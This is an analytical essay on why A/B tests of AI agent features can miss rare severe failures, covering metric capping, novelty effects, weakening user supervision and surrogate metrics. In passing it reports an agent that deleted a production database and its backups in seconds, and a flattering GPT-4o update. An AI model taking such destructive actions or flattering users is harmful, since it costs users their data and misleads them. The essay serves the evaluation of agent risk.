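A company can also count a more frequent event that tends to precede a severe failure. For example, Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. On November 6, 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA began examining whether a software fix had solved the problem, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so counting crashes would not have revealed the problem.

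A test that measures near misses can need far fewer users. If there were 1,000 near misses for every severe failure in the confirmation example, 1% of users in the ask arm and 2% in the act arm would have one. The company could detect that difference with about 2,400 users per arm instead of 2.4 million.

The calculation assumes that near misses turn into severe failures equally often in both arms. Waymo's figures suggest that such ratios can differ a lot. About 1 in 18 injury crashes involved a serious injury or a death at the human rate, compared with about 1 in 60 for Waymo. The Waymo figure rests on only about three crashes. Counting all injury crashes would have understated how much safer Waymo's cars were. For another technology, a similar count could overstate safety. Waymo gives the example of a change that caused deaths but few serious injuries, which would look safe to anyone who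 counted only the injuries.

The assumption is especially doubtful when the agent asks for approval in only one arm. Suppose the company counts a near miss every time the agent addresses a confidential email to the wrong person, whether or not the email is sent. The same model will probably make that mistake equally often in both arms, so the test would show no difference in near misses even if users in the approval arm stopped some of the emails.

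Counting only the emails that went to the wrong person would be better. But users may be more careful with a contract than with a lunch invitation, so the mistakes that get through in the ask arm could be mostly harmless. To check, the company would have to compare how often misdirected emails cause severe losses in each arm, which would require a fair number of severe losses.

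## How capping and variance reduction remove extreme losses

A test can be large enough to include severe failures and still miss the harm they do. A few extreme values often create most of the noise in an average, so analysts commonly cap how much any one value can count. If those values measure real harm, the cap reduces both the noise and the amount of harm that shows up in the average.

Spotify's *What is Metric Capping?* suggests capping metrics such as revenue between the 95th and 99th percentiles because the tail contains "mostly noise". That is often true of revenue, since a new button rarely causes someone to spend $50,000, but the largest losses from an agent that has stopped asking for approval are much less likely to be noise.

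### Which methods change the quantity being estimated

Winsorizing, or capping, replaces values beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. If the 99th percentile of spending is $1,000, a customer who spent $50,000 counts as having spent $1,000. Trimming drops that customer from the calculation. A log transform replaces each amount with its logarithm, usually after adding 1 because zero has no logarithm. On that scale, a $200,000 loss is about 2.6 times as large as a $100 loss.

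Like capping, Huber estimation limits the influence of extreme values, but it does so more subtly. The ordinary mean is the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so distant values influence it strongly. Huber's method squares distances only up to a threshold and penalises larger distances in proportion to their size. A value's influence on the estimate therefore stops growing at the threshold, which Wang and Burke set at 1.345 standard deviations in their work for eBay. They prefer this method to capping, partly because it needs less tuning.

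Analysts who use any of these methods generally no longer estimate the average treatment effect. Capping, trimming and Huber estimation would still come close to it if the new version changed everybody's value by the same amount, but they are inaccurate when the effect is concentrated in the tail.

CUPED, short for "controlled experiments using pre-experiment data", reduces noise without changing the quantity estimated. Let Y be a user's outcome during the test and X the same user's activity beforehand. The analyst replaces Y with

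Y − θ(X − X̄), where θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X)

and X̄ is the average of X over all users. Random assignment makes X the same on average in both arms, so the adjustment removes differences that were there by chance before the test began. The variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between X and Y.

CUPED keeps the tails, but it wouldn't reduce the noise from severe failures much, because what someone did last month hardly predicts whether an agent will delete their files this month. In the ask arm of the confirmation example, ordinary value accounts for 400 of the 400,400 in variance, so even a perfect prediction of every user's ordinary value would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

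Post-stratification also uses information from before the test. The analyst sorts users into groups, such as heavy and light spenders, estimates the effect within each group, and averages the estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the population. If those shares are correct, this method too leaves the average effect unchanged.

The table shows the effect of each method on a $200,000 loss in the confirmation example. The calculations assume that ordinary value follows a bell curve and use a Huber threshold of 1.345 times the ordinary standard deviation of $20.

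| Method | Estimates the average effect? | What a $200,000 loss counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Winsorizing at the 0.1st percentile | Not in general | A loss of about $61 |
| Trimming the lowest 0.1% | Not in general | Nothing |
| Log transform | No | About 2.6 times a $100 loss |
| Huber estimation | Not in general | A loss of about $27 |
| Post-stratification | Yes, with true population shares | $200,000 |
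| CUPED | Yes | $200,000 |

### The confirmation example with a cap

Suppose the company measures net value per user, including losses from severe failures, and caps it at the 0.1st percentile. The cap leaves the values for 99.9% of users unchanged. Severe failures happen to only 1 or 2 users in 100,000, so all of them lie beyond the cap, and each counts as a loss of about $61.

The extra failure per 100,000 users in the act arm should lower average value by $2, but after capping it lowers the average by less than a tenth of a cent. The test therefore measures a gain of about $1 when the true effect is a loss of $1.

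Every user's value is the sum of a capped part and an excess beyond the cap, so the average effect is also a sum:

average effect = effect on the capped values + effect on the excess

In this example, the two terms are +$1 and −$2. Capping keeps the first and sets the second to zero.

Adding users makes the capped estimate more precise but leaves it wrong. A test with 2.4 million users in each arm could detect the rise in severe failures by counting them, but the capped metric would still show a gain of $1, give or take 4 cents. The metric would have the correct sign only if the cap let each failure count for more than $100,000.

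In smaller tests, a cap matters only if a severe failure occurs, which happens in about one test in four with 10,000 users per arm. Without a cap, a single failure in the act arm lowers that arm's average by $20 and raises the standard error of the difference to about $20. The $1 gain is no longer significant, and under the usual rule the company doesn't launch. Across all tests of this size, the company would launch the act version after about 70% of uncapped tests and 94% of capped ones. With 100,000 users per arm, it would launch after about 6% of uncapped tests and practically all capped ones.

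The uncapped metric prevents those launches because it usually becomes too noisy to show any benefit, not because it detects the harm. That noise would also stop a company from launching a harmless improvement.

### When the treatment creates the outliers

Capping is fairly safe if extreme values are unrelated to the treatment. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) make this assumption explicitly in *STATE*. They developed their method at Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, where a customer might place an unusually large order to treat friends to dinner. They write that such outliers "are not affected by treatment" but make its effect harder to measure.

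STATE first predicts each user's spending from earlier data. It then models the prediction errors with Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme values than a bell curve does. A user whose spending differs from the prediction by r gets a weight of

(v + 1) / (v + (r/σ)²)

where σ is the typical size of an error and v is smaller for heavier tails. The weight falls so fast that beyond a certain point, a larger loss has less influence on the estimate than a smaller one. If v were 3 and σ were $20, a $200,000 loss would have about a hundredth of the pull of a $2,000 loss.

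The method works well for Meituan's purpose. It reduced the variance of the estimated effect on spending by about 81%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95.2% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues calculated those figures from A/A tests, in which both arms get the same version. The true effect is therefore zero and the two arms' tails differ only by chance, so even a method that ignored the tail would give the right answer on average. Their simulations did include a treatment effect, but they added the outliers at random. Neither check covered cases where the treatment itself causes outliers.

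A dinner for friends is equally likely in both arms of a test, but losing a production database is more likely in the arm where the agent deletes things without asking. The extra outliers in that arm are part of the treatment's effect, and in the confirmation example they make up most of it.

Wang and Burke found a milder form of this problem when choosing caps. They simulated tests with a known effect and picked the percentile that brought the capped estimate closest to it. Larger effects needed a higher cap because more of the effect lay in the tail, where capping would remove valid information. For everyday use at eBay, they proposed assuming an effect in line with past experiments, such as 0.5% to 1.5%. That assumption is sensible for shopping, but a cap based on past experiments could easily be wrong for the first change that lets an agent delete files without being asked.

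They also found that capping each arm at its own 99th percentile can create false positives. In 500 simulated A/A tests, these caps sometimes differed by more than $100 between identical arms, and 79 tests were significant at the 10% level instead of the expected 50. With one cap calculated from both arms together, the number fell to 46. Wicker (2025) recommends the opposite in *Winsorizing and Trimming with Subgroups*, based on other simulations in which capping each arm separately reduced both bias and missed effects. The choice hardly matters for severe failures, because separate caps in the confirmation example would be losses of about $62 and $61, so either approach would remove nearly all the measured harm.

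ShareChat, an Indian social media company, is more open about when its method is unsuitable. Users of its live-streaming service buy virtual currency to give to performers, and the top 0.01% of users dominate the variance in spending. Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026) put these users in a separate group with a weight of about 0.0001 in *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*. Together with CUPED, this reduced the variance by more than 99%, compared with 48% for CUPED alone. They advise against the method when a test focuses on heavy spenders, as with a VIP programme.

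One user in 10,000 has a weight of 0.0001 in a plain average too, so that weight isn't necessarily a discount. Pokharna and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased, but they also call it relatively insensitive to effects found only among the heaviest spenders. These statements are hard to reconcile unless such users are more common in the tests than on the whole platform.

The grouping would also work differently for severe failures. ShareChat groups users by their spending in the previous 30 days, but a person whose files an agent deletes may have looked ordinary beforehand. If so, that person would be in the large group with nearly all the weight, and post-stratification would keep the loss and most of its noise.

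However, ShareChat's procedure also caps or removes values beyond the 99.999th percentile, typically affecting fewer than five users per test. Suppose the company in the confirmation example capped or removed the worst 1 in 100,000 outcomes. Severe failures happen to 1.5 users per 100,000 across the two arms, so the value at that percentile would be a $200,000 loss and capping would change nothing. Removing the worst 1 in 100,000 users would delete two thirds of the failures. If failures were ten times rarer, even this mild cap would reduce each one to a loss of about $85.

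Treatments can act on the tail. In one of ShareChat's more than 40 experiments, post-stratification increased the variance. Pokharna and colleagues attribute this partly to a treatment effect that occurred entirely among the heaviest spenders.

### Fat tails in the quality of ideas

Some companies have found a different kind of heavy tail, in the quality of their ideas. Most changes to a mature product do almost nothing, while a few bring large gains. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines how a company should divide a limited number of users among its tests when gains are distributed this way.

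In their model, each idea has an unknown true quality, which a test with n users measures with normally distributed error. The company calculates each idea's expected quality from the test result and its experience with past ideas, then launches every idea for which this is positive. If quality follows a power law with exponent α, the best strategy depends on whether α is above or below 3.

A rough argument shows why. The standard error of a test is proportional to 1/√n. A company that launches only ideas many standard errors above zero will find nearly all the ideas whose value exceeds some threshold T, which is also proportional to 1/√n. The total value of those ideas is proportional to 1/T^(α − 1), and so to n^((α − 1)/2). When α is below 3, the power of n is below 1, so each additional user in a test adds less than the one before, and the company should spread its users over many small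 tests. When α is above 3 and users are scarce, it should run a few large ones.

A 2018 draft of the paper, *A/B Testing*, applies this to 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging 19.4 million users each. For the main metric, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, the estimated α was 1.15. A test with 1 million users would have captured about 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%.

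The model also allows bad ideas to have a fat tail. On one of Bing's short-term metrics, the worst measured result was a fall of 13% and the best was a rise of 5.9%. Azevedo and colleagues count avoiding such negative outliers among the benefits of running many small tests. A small test will detect a change that makes a search page worse for everybody.

A change can also be terrible on average while leaving almost everybody better off. Suppose each severe failure in the confirmation example cost $20 million instead of $200,000. The act version would then lose $199 per user, but a test with 10,000 users per arm would still usually contain no severe failures and show a gain of $1. The model misses this case because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Azevedo and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for Bing, which has millions of users in each arm, and suggest extending the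 model to cases where it isn't. Even millions of users may be too few for the assumption to hold when disasters are rare.

The advice to run many small tests is therefore risky for changes that add autonomy. Twenty tests with 1 million users each would find more good ideas than one test with 20 million, but each would be too small to reliably detect a doubling of severe failures from 1 to 2 per 100,000.

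The framework can still be useful if the company can estimate the harm from something other than an ordinary A/B test. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), a short guide to the same approach by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, includes a cost of implementing each idea. With figures typical of Bing and no such cost, the company should launch any idea whose measured effect is more than 0.47 standard errors above zero. A cost equivalent to a 0.01% loss in quality raises that threshold to 2.39 standard errors. A company could add the expected loss from severe failures to this cost. In the confirmation example, that loss would be $2 per user, and adding it would rule out the act version.

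### What capping makes possible

Without capping or a similar adjustment, many tests would detect nothing. At ShareChat, a test on 10% of users could reliably detect a change in spending only if the change was at least about 136% of the average. Combining post-stratification with CUPED lowered that threshold to about 10%.

Suppose the act version in the confirmation example brought the same $1 gain but left the rate of severe failures at 1 per 100,000. The company should then launch it. Detecting the gain would take about 6,300 users per arm with a cap and 6.3 million without one. With 100,000 users per arm and no cap, the company would launch the act version after only about one in six tests.

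*Variance Weighted Estimators to Improve Sensitivity in Online Experiments* points out that reducing the variance also lets the company avoid enlarging the test, which would expose more users to a possibly harmful change.

More precise estimates don't always lead to better launch decisions, though. In *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) compared 28 ways of analysing 556 trials in Amazon's supply chain, checking each estimate against held-out data from the same trial. A method that capped 0.5% of values came closest to the effects measured in the held-out data. But the uncapped difference in means led to the decisions that lost the least money, counting both bad changes launched and good ones rejected. They recommend capping for measuring gains and the uncapped difference for deciding what to launch. This is good evidence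 against capping by default, although a loss too rare to appear in any of the trials could not have affected the comparison.

A company can also keep the cap and count severe failures separately. Each user either had one or didn't, so there is no extreme value to cap. *Outlier management*, a help page from the testing software company Optimizely, says that its caps apply to numeric metrics such as revenue and not to conversions. If its test were large enough to detect the rise in failures, the company in the confirmation example could multiply the extra failures per user by their average cost of $200,000, subtract the result from the $1 gain in the capped metric, and get the correct net loss of $1 per user.

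ShareChat does something similar by showing teams the raw metric beside the adjusted one, so they can see when the two move in opposite directions. It also requires high-risk launches to be confirmed over a longer period. An AI company could easily adopt both practices.

Counting failures separately restores only part of the information that capping removes. A failure that costs $20,000 and one that costs $20 million each add 1 to the count, so the company still needs to estimate the average cost of a failure, and a test contains too few failures to estimate it well.

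## How behaviour in a short test differs from behaviour months later

Even if a company counted every severe failure in a test and knew how much harm each one did, its figures would cover only the weeks of the test. People change how they use a new feature as they get used to it, so its benefits and harms can both change after launch. Few tests last long enough to show this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from industry and universities, cites a finding from 13 organisations that most experiments run for two weeks or less.

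### Novelty and primacy effects

A novelty effect is early interest that fades, which makes a feature look better in a short test than it will later. A primacy effect is early resistance that fades as people get used to a change, which makes the feature look worse. Both are kinds of user learning, in which people gradually change how they use a new version as they gain experience with it.

A simple curve shows how far a two-week average can mislead. Let S be the effect at the start and L the effect in the long run, and suppose the gap between them closes exponentially. The effect after t days is then

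L + (S − L)e^(−t/k)

where k is the number of days the gap takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. If k is 10, the average over the first two weeks is about 54% S and 46% L. The table gives two invented cases, in dollars per user per fortnight.

| | At the start | After two weeks | Two-week average | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty effect | +$2.00 | +$0.49 | +$1.08 | $0 |
| Primacy effect | −$1.00 | +$0.51 | −$0.08 | +$1.00 |

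With 10,000 users per arm, the company would probably launch the feature that soon becomes worthless and reject the one that would eventually be worth $1. If people learned more slowly, with k at 30 days, the two-week average would be 80% S and even less informative about the long run.

Microsoft once tested a change to msn.com that made a button open the Mail app instead of the Outlook.com email site. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly each day. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, think people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them further.

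Dmitriev and colleagues describe a milder case in the Edge browser, where a one-time message suggested that people add a favourite site to their new-tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on favourite sites rose by 2.07%. But the gain came from the visit in which the message appeared, and clicks did not change significantly in later visits.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Google's search ads team found that people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, which the team calls ads blindness, while people who see better ads become more willing to click. A short test of showing more ads could therefore record the extra clicks but miss most of the later loss of interest.

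Running the same test for longer doesn't isolate the effect of user learning, because the direct effect of changing the ads also drifts with the season and with other updates to the system (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). That drift can be larger than the learning effect.

To solve this, the team showed one group the new version and another the old one, often for about three months, and then gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from their earlier experience. This "post-period" gave reliable measurements, but only after the main test had ended.

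To follow the learning as it happened, the team drew a new group of users at random each day from a large pool of people who almost always saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. It then compared them with users who had been on the new version since the test began. Both groups saw the new version that day, so a difference in clicking reflected what the long-term users had learned.

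Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

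Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler method, which measures how much the difference between the arms changes from early to later in a test. It needs no extra groups and has more statistical power, but a seasonal change in a feature's effect can look like learning.

For most product changes, a short test gets the direction of the long-term effect right. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe considered reversals rare. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. There are exceptions. When Facebook limited notifications to the relevant ones, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

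This is good evidence that novelty effects seldom ruin an ordinary launch decision. It is weaker evidence about harmful changes, because companies usually stop a test early when its results are clearly bad, so they have less long-term data on those changes. The comparisons also concern metrics such as engagement, not severe failures.

### How people supervise an agent as they gain experience

People who use an agent also learn how closely they need to watch it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Users then had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

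Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

The longest turns grew as well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. However, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

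The doubling in auto-approval may overstate how much a typical person changes. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the figure on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Sadeghi and colleagues warn of the same problem in A/B tests, where the people with the most days of exposure are likely to be the most loyal users.

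A test on existing customers would include many who are already experienced. Short tests also tend to over-represent very active people, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Supervision of the agent is therefore likely to change most after a launch if the product, or the permission it gives the agent, is new to everyone.

### How exposure can grow after launch

If people come to delegate more and check less, severe failures will become more common after the test, even if the product stays the same. Suppose that in the first two weeks of the confirmation example, users watch closely and give the agent small tasks. Acting without asking then causes only 0.4 additional severe failures per 100,000 users, instead of 1. The extra loss is 80 cents per user and the gain is $1, so a company that measured both perfectly would find the act version better by 20 cents per user and launch it.

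Delegating more of the same work wouldn't make that decision wrong. If users later gave the agent twice as many tasks, the gain would be $2 and the loss $1.60 every two weeks. The result reverses only if the loss grows faster than the gain. For example, if users also checked less and twice as many mistakes per task got through, the loss would be $3.20. Acting would then be worse by $1.20 per user, leaving aside any time saved by checking less. Giving the agent tasks with more at stake could have the same effect.

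People seem to be giving Claude Code more important work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions and estimates their value from the price of similar freelance jobs. The average session's value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. More valuable work isn't necessarily more dangerous, but the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running data pipelines, also rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in operating software is more likely to affect a live service than a mistake in a draft.

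Supervision can weaken in the ask arm too. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). People who keep the prompts may also read them less carefully over time. Paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

The ask version might therefore protect people much less after several months than it did in the test. Severe failures could become more common in both arms while the difference between them shrank. In that case, a short test would underestimate the total harm and overestimate the benefit of asking.

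### Whether skill makes up for the extra exposure

Anthropic interprets its figures more favourably. It thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed, which doesn't necessarily mean they have given up oversight. Someone who approves every action rarely has to interrupt, so this change should increase both auto-approval and interruptions. Experienced users may also give clearer instructions and notice problems sooner.

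Other data also suggest that people get better at using AI. According to Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, long-standing users of Claude attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. The technology news site The Decoder puts their success rate about 4 percentage points higher after adjusting for task type and other differences.

In the study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those by experts still ended in a verified success, compared with 4% of those by novices. The ratings measure knowledge of the task's subject, not how long someone has used Claude Code.

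Experts also set off more actions with each prompt, about 12 in a typical session compared with about 5 for novices. Severe failures per prompt would therefore be more common among experts unless each of their actions was at least 58% less likely to cause one. That is possible, but success rates on ordinary tasks can't confirm it.

The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions can avoid a lot of wasted work without preventing any severe failures. Some failures also happen too fast for monitoring to help. The agent that deleted a production database and its backups took about nine seconds, so most people would not have noticed in time.

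*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons between kinds of work and kinds of action, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards was significant.

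Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which isn't a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

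These results count against the idea that people automatically become more careful as they hand over more control. But they come from developers' own accounts at one point in time. They don't show that anyone became less careful, or that people who approved more actions without close review had more failures.

### What data would settle the question

A company would need to follow the same users for months and record, for each user, how many risky actions the agent took without approval, how many were mistakes, and how many of those mistakes the user stopped in time. If supervision is getting worse, users will stop a smaller share of mistakes on similar tasks. If growing skill makes up for the extra exposure, severe failures per user will stay level or fall even as unapproved actions increase.

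Google's design could separate the effect of experience from differences between people. The company would give randomly chosen users the act version for six months, then give it for one day to others who had stayed on the ask version. Both groups would have the same agent that day and would differ only in their experience of unapproved actions. A company that already keeps a long-running holdout, a group of users left on an old version, could take the second group from it.

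The company could also add a post-period, in which it turns the approval prompts back on for everyone. If people who had spent six months without prompts then approved more dangerous commands than the rest, working without prompts would have made them less careful. If they approved fewer, that would be good evidence that they had learned to recognise danger.

The analysis would have to include people who had stopped using the product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that activity per remaining user can hold steady while total activity falls because others have left. Someone whose files an agent deleted is especially likely to leave, so comparing only the remaining users would make long experience look safer than it is.

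Counting severe failures would still take millions of users, so most companies would have to compare how often people stop ordinary mistakes instead. They would then have to judge whether someone who catches a wrong meeting time would also catch a command that deletes the company's backups.

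## Short-term metrics standing in for delayed harm

A company that can't wait months to see how a change turns out usually measures an earlier outcome and assumes it predicts the later one. Medical researchers do the same when they judge a cancer drug by whether it shrinks tumours, because finding out whether it lengthens lives takes years. Statisticians call the early outcome a surrogate for the later one. Clicks and completed tasks are surrogates when a company uses them to predict whether people will still value a product next year. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI collected before its flattering GPT-4o update were also surrogates.

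Platforms have little choice but to use short-term metrics as surrogates for long-term outcomes. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe all agreed that companies care most about results they check quarterly or yearly, and that ordinary experiments cannot feasibly run long enough to observe them. But a surrogate works only if whatever changes the outcome also changes the surrogate. If an agent deletes a file that nobody needs for three months, the deletion does not change how many tasks its user completes in the first two weeks.

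### Predicting a long-term outcome from early signals

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate: given the surrogate, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Suppose a new version of an assistant helps people complete more tasks. Prentice's condition holds if, among people who complete the same number of tasks, those with the new version are as likely to stay for a year as those with the old one.

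One early signal rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction:

1. The analyst takes past data that contain both the early signals and the long-term outcome for the same people, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the signals.
2. The company runs its experiment and records the early signals in both arms.
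3. The analyst uses the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome.
4. The analyst averages the predictions in each arm and subtracts one average from the other.

The simplest model multiplies the change in each signal by that signal's weight in the past data, then adds up the results. For example, suppose each extra completed task predicts 0.4 percentage points more retention (the share of users who stay), and each extra active day predicts 1 point more. A version that adds two tasks and half a day would then have a predicted effect of 1.3 points.

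The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. The company must assign users at random, or adjust for any differences between the arms. Prentice's condition must hold for the signals taken together. Finally, people with the same early signals and background must have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the past data as in the experiment. A company can ensure random assignment, but it can't test the other two assumptions with the data the method uses, because the experimental data don't include the long-term outcome.

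Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a Californian job programme for welfare recipients, where they already knew the long-term outcome. In a randomised trial in Riverside that followed 5,445 people for nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. They fitted a model to data from three other places, applied it to Riverside's first six quarters, and estimated a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gives 11.7 points, which is too high because the early gains faded. A surrogate index can therefore correct for an effect that shrinks over time, but with only one quarter of data it gave an estimate of 1.1 points.

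### How a better surrogate can go with a worse outcome

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment worsens an outcome even though it improves a surrogate measure associated with better outcomes. This can happen because the treatment can also affect the outcome in ways that the surrogate doesn't capture. Warfarin, for example, prevents strokes in people with a common heart-rhythm disorder, but it can also cause fatal bleeding, and a trial that counted only strokes would miss those deaths.

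An unmeasured common cause can also mislead the analyst. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. A company that ignored this would overestimate how much retention it could gain by getting people to watch more, because changes to the service don't give people more free time.

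The third source is that effects differ between people. A change could greatly increase viewing among subscribers who would have stayed anyway, while slightly reducing it among those who were thinking of leaving. The table gives an invented example of such a case, with 10,000 users who are each either active or inactive during a test.

| | Loyal users | Wavering users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
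| Number of users | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Active with the old version | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Active with the new version | 5,600 | 800 | 6,400 |
| Chance of staying a year if inactive | 95% | 20% | |
| Chance of staying a year if active | 96% | 70% | |
| Stay a year with the old version | 7,640 | 900 | 8,540 |
| Stay a year with the new version | 7,656 | 800 | 8,456 |

The new version makes 1,400 more people active. Being active makes both kinds of users more likely to stay, and the new version affects retention only by changing activity. Even if the company assigns versions at random, it still loses 84 customers because of the new version.

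A surrogate index would predict the opposite. On the old version, 90.8% of active users and 80% of inactive users stay, so the index would predict a gain of 151 customers. The 10.8-point gap is the true average effect of being active, but the prediction is still wrong because Prentice's condition fails. The new version makes more of the wavering users inactive, so only 70% of its inactive users stay, compared with 80% on the old version. The company would have to wait a year to find this out.

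In *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) derive a test that can rule out the paradox when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no and the treatment acts only through the surrogate. The surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a positive threshold, which the analyst can calculate from past data and the new experiment. With the numbers in the table, being active would have to raise retention by more than 81 percentage points. Because 80% of inactive users stay anyway, the most it could raise retention is 20 points, so no amount of such data could rule out the paradox.

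A surrogate can also get the average effect right and still hide serious harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which Prentice's condition holds, and the treatment helps 26.5% of people but harms 23.5%. The share of good outcomes therefore rises by 3 percentage points, even though nearly a quarter of people are harmed.

### Heart drugs and a broken search engine

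The best-known surrogate paradox concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular beats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so judged by the surrogate, the drugs were working very well. According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

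Hsiao and Parast write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) that the mistake had killed thousands of people by the time researchers discovered it. Yin and colleagues cite an estimate that one of the drugs caused more than 50,000 deaths. The trial could correct the mistake with about 1,500 patients because their risk of death was already high; about 1 in 29 of those on the placebo died. If deaths had been as rare as severe failures are in the confirmation example, a trial of that size would almost certainly have missed the harm.

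In 2012 Kohavi and other Microsoft researchers described an equally clear but harmless case from the company's search engine, Bing. During an experiment, a bug gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were so bad.

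Queries per user equals queries per session multiplied by sessions per user. Bad results raise queries per session immediately, but they should eventually reduce sessions per user as people give up on the search engine. Bing later made its results worse on purpose to study this. Sigerson and colleagues recount that people put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Sessions per user is therefore a better surrogate than queries per user, although it takes longer to respond.

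Social media companies have found similar reversals, in which acting on the early figures would have been a mistake. Facebook chose a random group of users and turned off some of the signals it used to demote low-quality posts for them, mainly signals for clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, and watch time was 0.5% lower than the comparison group's after three weeks but higher after three months.

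### What task completion leaves out

An AI company might find that people who complete many tasks in their first two weeks with an assistant are much more likely to be subscribers a year later. This relationship could be strong, stable and even causal. But if the assistants in the company's past data asked for approval, the data would contain few or no cases in which an assistant deleted a folder without asking. The company therefore couldn't use the data to estimate how much harm such a deletion does or how often one follows a productive first two weeks.

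Predicting retention perfectly wouldn't solve the problem, because retention is also a surrogate for whether the assistant does people more good than harm. If every victim of the additional severe failures in the confirmation example cancelled, retention would fall by 0.001 percentage points, too little for the company to notice beside the effect of the time saved.

Suppose instead that the company predicts net value in dollars, including losses from severe failures that it discovers only after the test. In its past data, each additional task completed in two weeks is associated with 50 cents more net value. Users in the act arm complete two more tasks on average, so the surrogate index predicts a gain of $1 per user, while the true effect is a loss of $1 per user.

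The past data include the severe failures of assistants that asked, which cost $2 per user. But those failures lower the model's prediction equally for both arms, so the $2 cancels when the analyst subtracts one arm from the other. The past data don't include the act arm's additional $2 of losses. Among people who complete the same number of tasks, those in the act arm lose $2 more on average, so Prentice's condition fails and the past data aren't comparable with the act arm.

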